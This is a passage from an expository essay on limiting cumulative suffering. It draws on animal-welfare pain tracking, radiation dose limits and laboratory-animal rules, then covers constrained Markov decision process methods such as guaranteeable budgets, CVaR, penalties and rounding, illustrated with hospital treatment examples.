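The Welfare Footprint method, which researchers use to compare harms to animals, postpones the choice of v. It records how long an animal spends in pain at each of several intensities, such as hurtful, disabling and excruciating. *Pain-Track*, which describes the procedure, divides the course of an injury into segments and estimates the share of each intensity in each segment. In its example of a leg fracture, the first segment lasts 60 minutes and contains 6 minutes of excruciating pain, 42 of disabling pain and 12 of hurtful pain. Adding up the segments gives the total time at each intensity.

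Under the axioms of Kahneman and his co-authors, the order of moments doesn't matter, so the time spent at each intensity determines the total for any choice of v. A hospital that is unsure how much worse disabling pain is than hurtful pain could record the time spent in each and decide on the weights later. It could also set a separate budget for each intensity, such as 100 hours of hurtful pain and one hour of excruciating pain. Each intensity then has an ordinary running total, though the state has to include all of them.

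But the 6 minutes of excruciating pain are an average over animals. *Pain-Track* multiplies 60 minutes by 10%, the share of the population that it expects to be in excruciating pain. If the same animals are in that pain throughout the hour, one in ten endures it for 60 minutes and the others don't experience it at all. Such averages can show whether a farm meets an expectation budget, but checking an every-trajectory budget requires a record of what happened to each animal.

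The totals also depend on which harms the researchers include. *The Welfare Impact of Heat Stress in South American Beef Cattle* applies the method to the discomfort of being too hot and leaves out pain from diseases that heat causes. It calls its estimate of the harm conservative. In a budget, the same omission would let the animals suffer more than the limit allows.

### Accounts that institutions already keep

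Radiation protection uses several of these records. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's 2007 recommendations limit a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over fixed five-year periods, with at most 50 mSv in any one year. A worker who receives 50 mSv in each of the first two years of a period has reached the five-year total of 100 mSv and can have no further occupational exposure for the remaining three. To apply the five-year limit, the employer needs only a total that resets at the start of each period. But fixed periods also allow a worker to receive 100 mSv in the last two years of one period and another 100 mSv in the first two years of the next.

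NASA's *Radiation Protection Technical Brief* (2023) requires an astronaut's total career dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 mSv, regardless of age or sex. American nuclear workers may receive up to 50 mSv a year, as the American Nuclear Society's *Deep Space* notes, so they could reach the astronauts' career limit in twelve years.

NASA's earlier standard limited astronauts' career radiation exposure by risk instead of dose. The National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) explains that planned career exposure could not raise an astronaut's risk of dying from cancer by more than 3 percentage points, at a 95% confidence level. Women's estimated risk was higher, so they had a smaller lifetime allowance and fewer opportunities to fly, according to Axios' *NASA should change astronaut radiation limits, report says* (2021). A budget can therefore allow everyone the same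 dose or the same risk, and the same choice arises for suffering if one treatment hurts some patients more than others.

An astronaut should not fly a mission that would put them over the limit. But Axios reported that the National Academies expected a Mars mission to exceed even 600 mSv and suggested that NASA would need a waiver process. If an agency can waive a limit for its most dangerous missions, the limit gives no guarantee on those missions.

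European Union Directive 2010/63 restricts the reuse of laboratory animals. When a laboratory could use a previously unused animal instead, it may reuse an animal only if the earlier procedures caused no more than moderate suffering, the animal has fully recovered, and the new procedure is mild, moderate or entirely under anaesthesia from which the animal does not wake. A veterinarian must also take the animal's lifetime experience into account. In exceptional circumstances the authorities may allow reuse after one severe procedure, but not after two.

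The directive's fixed rules therefore combine a running maximum with a test of recovery. They set no numerical limit on total suffering, so only the veterinarian's advice protects an animal from a long series of moderate procedures. When the rules exclude an animal, the experiment can still use another with no recorded suffering. This spreads the suffering over more animals without necessarily reducing it.

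### Errors in the record

A promise about recorded suffering covers actual suffering only if the record is accurate. Suppose that the hospital underestimates each period's suffering by at most e. If $\hat c_t$ is the recorded amount and the recorded total stays within B, then over H periods

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} (\hat c_t + e) \;\le\; B + He.$$

The hospital has promised B but can guarantee only B + He. To guarantee B, it has to keep the recorded total within B − He.

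In the two-period treatment example, an error of at most 0.5 per period requires a margin of 1. Its cost depends on the budget.

| Promised limit | Limit on the recorded total | Most benefit without the margin | Most benefit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 | No policy keeps it |

With a limit of 10, the margin takes up room that no treatment could have used. With a limit of 14, the margin rules out the strong treatment after a painful first period. With a limit of 8, the margin leaves the hospital unable to promise anything.

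Over a long course of care, the full margin can exceed the budget itself. With monthly errors of up to 0.5, the full margin over ten years is 60. If the errors are independent and average zero, they largely cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, then shows that a margin of 17 is enough with a probability of at least 99%. But a hospital that uses this smaller margin replaces an every-trajectory budget with a chance limit. Errors in a consistent direction don't cancel, and they are likely in long illnesses because people neglect duration when they remember suffering.

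The choice of record affects how errors build up. If each period's suffering is underestimated by at most e, a running maximum is at most e too low, however many periods it covers. A total over a window of k periods is at most ke too low, and a discounted sum is at most e/(1 − γ) too low, or 10e for γ = 0.9. NASA's earlier standard used a confidence level to account for uncertainty, so it allowed a smaller dose when the estimated risk was less certain.

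### What the account shows at the start

A patient may have suffered for years before coming to the hospital. If the budget limits the suffering the hospital may impose, the running total starts at zero. If it limits suffering over the patient's whole life, the total must start with all the suffering the patient has already experienced, whatever the cause.

Existing radiation rules differ on whether earlier doses count. NASA's career limit counts only radiation from spaceflight, so an astronaut who received a dose in an earlier job on the ground starts with the full allowance. The American allowance for exceptional doses starts out smaller for a nuclear worker whose earlier doses were above the normal limits.

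An opening balance doesn't make the calculation harder, because a patient with earlier suffering of C₀ starts with a remaining budget of B − C₀. *Sauté RL* includes the budget in the starting state so that one policy can serve people with different budgets. C₀ is often only an estimate from the patient's memory, but its error is added to the total once rather than every period.

Counting earlier suffering against the budget can severely affect the patient. In the three-month example with a budget of 8, a patient who arrives in a flare with no earlier suffering can have an intensive course and expect 18.9 units of health. One who arrives with earlier suffering of 5 has 3 left, so the hospital can give only gentle courses, and the expected health falls to 15.9. The limit protects this patient from further pain by ruling out the treatment that works best. A patient who arrives with 6 has only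 2 left, which even three gentle courses would exceed.

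## When a budget cannot be guaranteed

Before a hospital promises a limit on every trajectory, it should work out the smallest limit it can keep.

### The least guaranteeable budget

The least guaranteeable budget is the smallest amount z for which some policy keeps all suffering from now on within z with probability one. Write $k_t(s)$ for this amount in state s at time t, and $k_t(s,a)$ for the amount needed if the hospital starts with treatment a. After the last period $k_{H+1}(s) = 0$, and for every earlier period

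$$k_t(s,a) = \max_{(s',c)\,:\,P_t(s',c \mid s,a) > 0} \big[\, c + k_{t+1}(s') \,\big], \qquad k_t(s) = \min_a k_t(s,a).$$

For each possible outcome of the treatment, the hospital adds the immediate suffering to $k_{t+1}(s')$, the least budget needed from the next state. The treatment requires a budget equal to the largest of these sums, which leaves at least $k_{t+1}(s')$ after every outcome. With any smaller budget, there is a positive probability that the worst outcome occurs and leaves a budget too small for any policy to guarantee.

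In period 2 of the two-period example, the strong treatment requires a budget of 8 and the mild one requires 2, so the lowest budget the hospital can guarantee from that point is 2. Period 1 causes suffering of 0 or 6, so the lowest budget the hospital can guarantee over both periods is the larger of 0 + 2 and 6 + 2, which is 8. It can still meet an expectation budget of 5 by always using the mild treatment. McMahan calculates expected suffering with a similar recursion, which weights the possible next states by their probabilities instead of taking the worst one.

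In the three-month example, an intensive course needs a budget of 7 in month 1, 6 in month 2 and 5 in month 3, while a gentle one needs 3, 2 and 1. The hospital can safely give a course whenever the patient's remaining budget is at least the amount the course needs that month. Castellano and colleagues prove that, in their model, a policy based on the state and the remaining budget is safe exactly when it never chooses an action that needs more than what is left. The hospital can therefore rule out unsafe treatments first and then look for the most beneficial of those that remain.

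If relief counts as negative suffering and the budget must hold at every moment, the hospital has to replace any negative value of k in the recursion with zero, because it cannot count relief before the patient has had it.

### Calculating it without a last period

In Castellano and colleagues' model, the process ends when it reaches a final state. This may take any number of steps, so there is no fixed last period to work backwards from. Their algorithm sets k to zero for every state and action, computes the right-hand side of the recursion, and repeats this with the new values. The values never fall and never exceed the true values, and Castellano and colleagues prove that they converge to the true values.

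Starting from zero matters because the recursion has other solutions. In the left-or-right example, the algorithm settles at 0 for going right and 1 for going left. If it started from 5 everywhere, including the final state, it would settle at 5 and 6, which also satisfy the recursion but are 5 too high.

Castellano and colleagues also varied the expectation budget in their simulations of this example. Even with a budget of 1, the controller goes left with probability 1/2, so its damage exceeds 5 in about 1.6% of episodes. Its average reward is only 1, compared with 5 for the safe policy. The 2021 simulations don't test the algorithm on a large problem. Later work, such as *Beyond Hard Constraints*, uses the remaining budget to keep systems safe when they learn from recorded data.

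Sometimes no finite budget is enough, even if the process is certain to end. Suppose each month of an illness causes suffering of 1, and the illness then ends with probability 1/2, whatever the hospital does. Mean total suffering is 2. But the illness could always last another month, so the recursion becomes k = 1 + k. This has no finite solution, and the algorithm's value rises by 1 in every round without converging.

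### Only possible outcomes matter

The recursion uses probabilities only to determine which outcomes are possible. A hospital therefore doesn't need to estimate them accurately, as long as it has seen every possible outcome at least once. Suppose that every possible outcome has a probability of at least μ. Castellano and colleagues prove that the hospital finds all of them with probability at least 1 − δ if it observes each action in each state

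$$N \ge \frac{1}{\mu} \ln \frac{2\,|S|^2\,|A|}{\delta}$$

times, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The flare example has two states and two courses, and its rarest outcome has a probability of 10%. With δ = 1%, 74 observations of each course in each state are enough. Learning a nearly optimal policy takes more data, because the hospital then has to estimate how likely each outcome is.

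But the hospital cannot determine μ from its data. If a treatment has a complication in one patient in a hundred, there is about a 48% chance that the complication won't appear in 74 observations. Missing an outcome can never make the calculated budget too high, but it can make it too low, and the hospital would then promise a limit it cannot keep.

A rare harm can also change which treatment is safest. Suppose that in the two-period example, the mild treatment has a complication in one patient in 1,000, which adds 20 to that patient's suffering. If every patient gets the mild treatment, the complication raises the mean total only from 5 to 5.02, but it raises the worst total from 8 to 28. In period 2, the strong treatment, which has no complication, needs a remaining budget of 8, while the mild one needs 22. The smallest budget the hospital can guarantee is now 14, and it can do so only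 by giving every patient the strong treatment. Ruling out the rare complication therefore more than doubles mean suffering, from 5.02 to 11.

A hospital faces the opposite problem if it assumes that any treatment could cause any amount of suffering, however unlikely. It then cannot guarantee any finite budget. If it instead rates monthly suffering on a scale from 0 to 10, it can guarantee a total of at most 120 over a year, but only because the scale allows no higher total. A useful guarantee therefore depends on someone's judgement about which harms to leave out.

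A budget is easier to guarantee if it covers only the suffering that the hospital imposes. If the hospital can stop treatment at any time without causing more suffering of this kind, the smallest budget it can guarantee is always zero. The patient may still suffer from the illness, but that suffering is outside the budget.

### Wrong probabilities

Mean benefit and expectation budgets do depend on the probabilities, and robust constrained MDPs are designed for when those probabilities may be wrong. The hospital starts from a nominal model, its best estimate, and considers every model within a distance ρ of it. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) requires the policy to meet an expectation budget under all of these models. Among the policies that do, it looks for the one with the highest expected reward under whichever model is worst for the reward.

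Its main example shows why the policy needs a record of the past. The first step randomly provides one unit of either reward or a second good, called utility, each with probability 1/2 in the nominal model. The decision-maker then adds one unit of either, and expected utility must be at least 1. A decision-maker who remembers the first step adds whichever is missing, so both totals are always 1, whatever the probabilities are.

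Without memory, the decision-maker has to choose utility with a fixed probability q. Suppose the true probability of each first outcome could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. In the worst case for utility, the first step provides only 0.4 utility on average, so q must be at least 0.6. In the worst case for reward, the first step provides only 0.4 reward on average and, with q at 0.6, the second adds another 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The two worst cases cannot both be true, but a decision-maker without memory has to choose a q that allows for both.

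The guarantee is still about averages. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* proves that, with high probability, a policy learned from enough samples misses the requirement by at most ε under the worst model and has a worst-case reward within ε of the best possible. For two of the three distance measures it considers, the number of samples needed grows roughly with H⁵/ε², where H is the number of periods, so doubling H multiplies the number of samples by about 32. In the paper's tests, the learned policy always met the requirement on one benchmark problem and mostly met it on another.

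How well this approach handles omitted harms depends on how it measures the distance between models. Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one model into the other. With ρ = 0.01, the hospital must allow for a 1% chance of any state in its model, even one to which the nominal model gives zero probability after the chosen treatment. If that state adds 20 units of suffering, the 1% chance uses up 0.2 units of an expectation budget. The other two measures, the chi-squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, divide by the nominal probability. They become infinite if an outcome has zero nominal probability but a positive true probability, so they exclude any outcome that the nominal model excludes. None of the three measures accounts for a state that is missing from the model's list of states.

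Such a margin cannot work in the same way for a budget that must hold on every trajectory. Under total variation, any ρ above zero makes every listed state a possible result of every treatment, so the smallest budget that can be guaranteed would be the same for a tiny ρ as for a large one.

### Limits on the chance and size of a breach

If the hospital cannot guarantee a budget, it can limit how often patients exceed it or by how much. Suppose the budget in the two-period example is 7, which is 1 below the smallest budget the hospital can guarantee. The expected overrun in the table is the mean excess, $\mathbb{E}[(C-7)^+]$.

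| Policy in period 2 | Possible totals | Chance of exceeding 7 | Expected overrun | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always mild | 2 or 8 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Strong only if period 1 was painless | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Strong only if period 1 was painful | 2 or 14 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 7 |

Under a chance limit of 50%, the best policy is the last one, which raises the total to 14 for every patient who will exceed 7 anyway. If the hospital instead limits the expected overrun to 1, the best policy gives every patient a total of 8. The mean benefit is the same, but every patient now exceeds the budget by 1.

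The hospital can guarantee a budget of 8, but it may prefer a chance limit because that allows more benefit. If at most a share δ of patients may exceed 8, the hospital can always give the strong treatment after a painless first period and give it with probability 2δ after a painful one. The mean benefit is then 7 + 6δ, for δ up to 1/2. When δ is 10%, patients with a painful first period get the strong treatment with probability 0.2, and the mean benefit is 7.6. All the permitted risk falls on these patients, whose chance of exceeding 8 rises from 10% before treatment to 20% after period 1.

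Lu and Yi also track the remaining budget when limiting the chance of exceeding it, and they measure the budget in units of a fixed size. They round each period's suffering up and the budget down, so the true chance of exceeding the budget is never higher than the calculated one.

### The mean of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean total among a chosen share w of patients with the highest totals. Under the policy with a benefit of 7.6, 90% of patients have a total of 8 and 10% have 14. CVaR is 14 for the worst 10% of patients and 11 for the worst 20%, because half of that larger group has a total of 8. The expected overrun above 8 is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for a limit on the expected overrun, which is a different quantity.

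They are connected by a formula that Xia and colleagues attribute to Rockafellar and Uryasev:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_w(C) = \min_y \Big\{\, y + \tfrac{1}{w}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(C-y)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

For w = 0.1, the minimum is at y = 8 and equals 8 + 0.6/0.1 = 14.

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, used this formula to find the policy with the lowest CVaR. They first fix the threshold y and look for the policy with the smallest expected overrun above it. The state for this problem is the pair (s, y), and y falls by the amount of suffering in each period, just like a remaining budget. (With discounting, they also rescale it.) Without discounting, the smallest expected overrun follows from backward induction:

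$$W_{H+1}(s,y) = \max(0, -y), \qquad W_t(s,y) = \min_a \sum_{s',\,c} P_t(s',c \mid s,a)\, W_{t+1}(s', y-c).$$

They then choose the initial y that gives the lowest CVaR. This step can take a lot of computation because each candidate y requires solving another MDP.

A hospital usually wants the most benefit under a limit on CVaR, not the lowest CVaR. The formula helps here too. The CVaR is at most L exactly when some y satisfies

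$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-y)^+\big] \le w\,(L-y).$$

For a given y, this is an expectation budget on the overrun, so the best policy may need a lottery. If the mean of the worst 20% must be at most 11, then y = 8 allows an expected overrun of 0.2 × (11 − 8) = 0.6. The best policy is again the one with a benefit of 7.6.

The share w determines how close the promise comes to a guarantee. With w = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as w approaches zero, CVaR approaches the highest possible total. Bäuerle and Ott illustrate this with a gambler who starts with 5 and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. If she cares about the mean of the worst 88% of outcomes, she should bet everything in every game, which leaves her with nothing about two times in three and with 160 otherwise. If she cares only about the mean of the worst 2.5%, she should never bet.

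When a rare harm becomes possible, CVaR changes much less than the smallest budget that can be guaranteed. In the example with the complication, if the mild treatment is always given, the complication raises the mean for the worst 10% of patients from 8 to 8.17, but it raises the highest total from 8 to 28. CVaR can also be finite when no budget can be guaranteed. For the illness that may always last another month, the mean of the worst 10% is 5.25. But a low group mean does not make the patient who suffers 28, or who is ill for twenty months, any better off.

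Recalculating CVaR after each period can also force the hospital to abandon its own plan. Suppose it has limited the mean of the worst 20% to 11, so it plans to give the strong treatment with probability 0.2 after a painful first period. If it then applies the same limit to only the patients who have had that period, it can accept a probability of only 0.1. Bäuerle and Ott suggest fixing the threshold instead of the 20% share. After a painful first period the threshold falls from 8 to 2, and a policy that minimises the expected overrun at the start also minimises it from this point on.

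### Treating a patient who is already over the budget

If every breach scores minus infinity, all treatments score the same for a patient who cannot stay within the budget. The hospital then has no reason to prefer the mild treatment, even if the strong one would cause much more pain.

A large finite penalty can have the same effect. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to reason by learning from a larger one. Each step has a cost, which is higher the less probable the step is under the larger model, and the average cost so far must never exceed a limit. Once a text breaks the limit, every later step gets the same penalty, however good or bad it is. This does little harm in training because the model can abandon the text and start another, but a hospital cannot do the same with a patient.

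*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* uses a different rule, under which the policy maximises reward alone wherever no action can meet the requirement. The paper shows that its policy is very unlikely to reach such a situation, but a patient may start in one. In the three-month example, a patient who starts in a flare with 2 units left would get the plan with the most health, as if there were no budget. That plan has a mean suffering of 7.8.

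With a penalty on the size of the excess, the hospital can still choose between treatments when it cannot guarantee the budget. Jiang and colleagues subtract λ from the reward for each unit of suffering above the budget. In the three-month example, starting with an intensive course brings 3 more units of health and 4 more of suffering than using gentle courses throughout. For the patient with 2 units left, all 4 of those extra units are above the budget, so the hospital starts with the intensive course if λ is below 0.75 and with the gentle one if it is higher.

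The hospital can also give the budget strict priority. It first uses the recursion for W to find the treatments with the smallest expected overrun, then chooses the most beneficial of them. As long as the remaining budget is at least k, the smallest expected overrun is zero and the treatments that achieve it are exactly the safe ones, so the rule gives the same policy as the every-trajectory budget. Under this rule, the patient with 2 units left receives gentle courses throughout, which exceed the budget by 1.

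The hospital still has to decide whether to minimise the mean excess or the worst possible one. Suppose the budget in the two-period example is 7 and the mild treatment can cause the rare complication. After a painful first period, the mild treatment has a mean excess of 1.02 and a worst excess of 21, while the strong treatment always exceeds the budget by 7. The hospital would therefore choose the mild treatment to minimise the mean excess and the strong one to minimise the worst excess.

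Strict priority can also deny the patient a large health gain. In the three-month example, it would rule out the intensive course for the patient with 2 units left even if that course brought 300 more units of health instead of 3.

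## Computing and learning a policy for one account

Backward induction over the running total finds the best policy that stays within a budget on every trajectory. The amount of computation depends on how many different totals can arise, and in the worst case that number doubles with every period. The calculation also requires a list of everything each treatment can do to a patient, which a hospital may not have.

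### Fitting painful treatments into the budget

Suppose a patient's condition stays the same for four months. Each month the hospital can give or skip one painful extra treatment, and nothing is random. The suffering budget is 10.

| Month | Benefit | Suffering | Benefit per unit of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |

The treatment in month 1 has the highest benefit, both in total and per unit of suffering. But it leaves only 4 units of the budget, so only the last treatment still fits, and the total benefit is 17. The best plan skips month 1 and treats in months 2 and 3, which uses all 10 units and gives a total benefit of 19. The hospital cannot find this plan by rating the treatments one at a time, because the value of each depends on which others fit in the budget with it.

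This is the knapsack problem again. Under an expectation budget, a lottery would remove the difficulty. The hospital could treat everyone in month 1 and four in five patients, chosen by lottery, in month 2, for mean suffering of 10 and a mean benefit of 21. But the patients treated in both months would each reach a total of 11. Under an every-trajectory budget, lotteries don't improve the result, so the hospital has to solve the knapsack problem itself.

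McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under an anytime budget is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and no chance events. They turn any knapsack problem into a decision problem in which period i offers item i, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. A fast method for finding the best policy would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. With two accounts, even finding a policy that stays within both budgets is NP-hard.

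### How many totals can arise

Planning by running total still takes less work than comparing whole plans. In the example, it gives the following values.

| Month | Running total so far | Best choice | Benefit still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Skip | 19 |
| 2 | 0 | Treat | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | Skip | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | Treat | 13 |
| 3 | 5 | Treat | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | Skip | 4 |
| 4 | 0, 5 or 6 | Treat | 4 |
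| 4 | 10 | Skip | 0 |

McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity D as the largest number of distinct running totals that can arise at any one time. Here D is 7, because the patient can finish with a total of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 or 10. Nine of the 16 possible plans stay within the budget, but some share a total. For example, treating only in month 2 and treating only in month 3 both give 5.

Shared totals save much more work when care lasts longer. If suffering comes in whole numbers and the budget is 10, there are at most 11 possible totals, whatever the number of months. Over 40 months the table needs at most 440 entries, but there are 2⁴⁰ plans, more than a trillion. The saving disappears if no two sets of treatments have the same total. If the amounts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the budget is large enough, the number of totals doubles every month and exceeds a billion after 30 months.

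The running time that McMahan and Zhu prove for exact planning is proportional to

$$H \times S^2 \times A \times n \times D,$$

where H is the number of periods, S the number of states, A the number of actions and n the largest number of different amounts of suffering that one action can cause. In each period the planner goes through up to S × D pairs of a state and a total. For each pair it compares A actions, each of which can lead to at most n × S new pairs.

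They also show that D depends on the precision of the amounts. If k binary digits are enough to write each amount, D is at most $H \times 2^{k+1}$, so every extra digit doubles the bound. The problem is therefore "fixed-parameter tractable", meaning that for a fixed precision the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The running time is still polynomial if the number of digits grows no faster than the logarithm of that size.

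A hospital can choose this precision. If it rates suffering monthly in whole numbers from 0 to 10, at most 1,201 totals can arise in ten years. Rating to two decimal places raises that maximum to 120,001, although few patients could distinguish a pain of 6.41 from one of 6.42. McMahan and Zhu point out that all computers store numbers with fixed precision, so in practice their method always runs in polynomial time. They acknowledge that it can still be far too slow. For amounts stored in 64 bits, their bound on D is more than 10¹⁹ times the number of periods.

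### Rounding the totals

When too many totals can arise, McMahan and Zhu merge those that are close together. For a hospital that can tolerate an overrun of ε, the method has three steps:

1. Choose the unit ℓ = ε/H.
2. Round each period's suffering down to a multiple of ℓ, and add the result to an approximate total.
3. Plan as before, but require the approximate total to stay within B.

Each rounding loses less than ℓ, so over H periods the approximate total falls less than ε below the true one. If the approximate total is at most B, the true total is at most B + ε. Every policy that stays within the budget on true totals also does so on rounded totals, so the computed policy's benefit is at least as high as the best exact policy's. If suffering is never negative, at most HB/ε + 1 approximate totals can arise, which is 4,801 for ten years of monthly decisions with B = 40 and ε = 1. The bound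 on the running time then grows with H³ and 1/ε².

Suppose the treatment in month 2 causes suffering of 5.4 instead of 5. Months 2 and 3 then add up to 10.4, so the best plan within a budget of 10 is to treat in months 1 and 4, with a benefit of 17. With a rounding unit of 1, the hospital rounds 5.4 down to 5 and chooses months 2 and 3. The benefit is 19, but the patient's total suffering exceeds the budget by 0.4. The guarantee only ensures that the overrun is at most 4.

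If no overrun is acceptable, the hospital can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε, so that any overrun of this smaller budget still falls within B. With a unit of 1, it has to plan with a budget of 6 and can treat only in month 1, for a benefit of 13. With a unit of 0.1, it plans with a budget of 9.6 and finds the plan with a benefit of 17.

A finer unit doesn't always recover the lost benefit. In the original example, treating in months 2 and 3 uses exactly 10. However small ε is, this plan's rounded total stays above 10 − ε, so the algorithm rejects it and returns a plan with a benefit of only 17. McMahan and Zhu guarantee only the benefit attainable with a budget of B − ε, and the attainable benefit rises in jumps as the budget grows.

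| Budget | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most benefit | 14 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 27 | 32 | 36 |

Between two listed budgets, the benefit stays at the value for the lower one, so it is still 17 at a budget of 9.99. A hospital that would accept a slightly higher limit can avoid the loss by promising a limit of 10.4 and planning with a budget of 10.

McMahan's algorithm for deterministic policies also avoids the loss. It rounds the benefit instead of the suffering, and it works for both every-trajectory budgets and expectation budgets.

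McMahan and Zhu prove that periods of relief can make even the tolerant version hard. If some steps reduce the suffering total and a single step can change it by far more than the budget B, it is NP-hard to match the best exact policy's benefit, even if the policy may exceed B by ε. Without relief, this difficulty cannot arise, because a treatment that causes suffering above B is never permitted.

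### What the timing tests measured

McMahan and Zhu tested their methods on knapsack problems in which the planner could take or leave an item in each period. They drew each item's reward and cost at random between 0 and 1. With 15 periods and a budget of 15, the exact method took about a minute. With 100 periods and a budget of 100, the rounding method took about 2 seconds in the slowest of ten trials when policies could exceed the budget by at most 10%. When policies could use up to twice the budget, it took at most 0.0008 seconds.

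The budget never restricted anything in either test. Each item uses at most 1 unit of budget, so all 15 items fit within a budget of 15 and all 100 within a budget of 100, and the best plan is to take every item. McMahan and Zhu chose a budget of 100 to produce as many different totals as possible. The times therefore measure how much computation the methods need, but not how good their plans are.

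In other tests with a budget of 10, McMahan and Zhu compared two methods over 10 to 50 periods. The rounding method earns at least the best exact reward, and the version that plans with a reduced budget earns at most that reward. Their rewards were close even in the worst trial, so both methods must have been nearly optimal. For up to 14 periods, the reduced-budget version matched the exact method in nearly every trial.

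Reducing the budget works well on these problems because most of them contain many small items. When one item no longer fits, another of nearly the same value usually does. A patient facing a few severe treatments is closer to the four-month example, where a small reduction in the budget can rule out the best plan.

### Learning by penalty

A hospital that doesn't know what its treatments do can use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trying actions and observing the results. McMahan and Zhu show that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy if the running total is part of the state. In their bound, the number of observations needed is proportional to D, so having more possible totals requires more observations as well as more computing time.

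*Sauté RL* leaves every action available and penalises breaches. Learning algorithms cannot work with an infinite penalty, so the method replaces the normal score with a fixed penalty n whenever the remaining budget is negative. This changes the task but not the learning algorithm, and *Sauté RL* combines the method with five existing algorithms.

A finite penalty prevents a breach only if it exceeds the extra benefit divided by the probability of the breach. In the two-period example with a budget of 8, giving the strong treatment after a painful first period adds 6 units of benefit and always breaks the budget, so any penalty above 6 prevents it. The penalty must be larger when breaches are rarer, and a hospital that is still learning doesn't know how rare they are.

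Removing the action avoids this problem, because the hospital only has to know whether a breach is possible. But it has to know this in advance, whereas a learner that is penalised for breaches can discover that a treatment breaks the budget by giving it to a patient.

Jiang and colleagues calculate how much protection a finite penalty gives. In one version of their method, any trajectory that exceeds the budget loses λ times its total suffering. They prove that the probability of a breach is then at most

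$$\frac{V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda B},$$

where $V_{\text{free}}$ is the most benefit attainable without a budget and $V_{\text{safe}}$ the most attainable under the every-trajectory budget. In the two-period example these are 10 and 7, so λ = 37.5 guarantees that at most 1% of patients exceed 8. This bound is very cautious. A breach there means a total of 14, so any λ above 6/14, or about 0.43, already prevents every breach.

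The penalty in *Sauté RL* also becomes a weaker deterrent towards the end of care, because it applies in each period that starts with a negative remaining budget. Over twelve months, a breach in month 3 incurs nine penalties, but a breach in month 11 incurs only one. Jiang and colleagues correct for this in another version of their method, where every breach incurs twelve penalties in total. A breach in month 3 incurs three at once and one in each of the nine later months, while a breach in month 11 incurs eleven at once and one in month 12.

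They prove that, with equal penalties, the best policy is also best under some limit on the chance of a breach. But the hospital cannot choose that limit directly. In the two-period example, half of all patients exceed 8 if the total penalty for a breach is below 6, and none do if it is above 6. No penalty makes the policy that takes exactly 10% of patients over 8 the only best policy.

In 2023, Jiang and colleagues tested their two learning methods on a 64-cell grid, where a simulated robot had to reach a goal and the short route led through pits. Each pit added between 1 and 1.5 to a running total, and the expected total for a run could be at most 2. Both methods met this limit after about 1,000 training runs. Of two earlier methods for the same kind of limit, one earned more reward but far exceeded the limit, and the other never met it. The limit was an expectation budget, so even the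 trained policies could exceed 2 in a single run. Researchers still use fixed penalties, as Zimmer and colleagues did in 2026 when training a language model to reason.

### Raising the budget during training

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, consider it nearly impossible to avoid all breaches when a program learns purely by trial and error. Their method, Simmer, aims to reduce breaches by starting training with a much stricter budget than the real one and raising it gradually. They observed that bursts of suffering above the limit tend to be smaller when the training budget is low. For example, a policy that exceeds a training budget of 4 by 3 still stays within a real budget of 8.

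They propose two ways to set the pace. The first uses a PI controller, a standard engineering device that corrects a quantity according to its current error and its accumulated past errors. Suppose the schedule calls for a training budget of 4, but the suffering in the latest round was 6. The error is −2, and if the controller responds with half the current error, it lowers the next round's budget by 1. A cap on each adjustment prevents sudden changes. The second uses a small separate learner to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. It gets its highest reward for lowering the budget after an unsafe round and for raising it after a very safe one.

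Simmer assumes that the task is solvable at every budget in the schedule. In the two-period example, the hospital cannot guarantee any budget below 8, so if the real budget is 8, training cannot start at a stricter one. If the real budget is 14, training could start at 8.

Sootla and colleagues tested Simmer on a pendulum that must swing upright while avoiding certain angles, and on simulated robots that must reach a goal, press buttons or push objects without entering hazardous areas. They compared it with methods that adjust a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training, a method that first learns a model of its surroundings, and training under a fixed budget. They conclude that gradually increasing the budget can make training safer, and call their approach a first step towards eliminating breaches.

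They also argue that tracking the remaining budget is often crucial under an expectation budget. In their illustration, two safe routes cross inside a hazardous area, and a robot that switches routes at the crossing stays in the area too long, so it has to know which route it took. This is consistent with the theorem that memory cannot improve averages, because the theorem concerns the best attainable averages, while Sootla and colleagues are interested in what learning algorithms find.

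### A capped price for a long-run average

Later work has produced stronger proofs about learning, but for a weaker promise. The 2026 algorithm by Yu and colleagues, which concerns long-run averages, keeps the running overrun z in the state. This is total suffering so far minus the allowances so far. In each step the learner receives the normal reward plus $\Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$, where

$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z \le 0,\\[2pt] \Lambda z^2/(2W) & \text{if } 0 < z \le W,\\[2pt] \Lambda\,(z - W/2) & \text{if } z > W. \end{cases}$$

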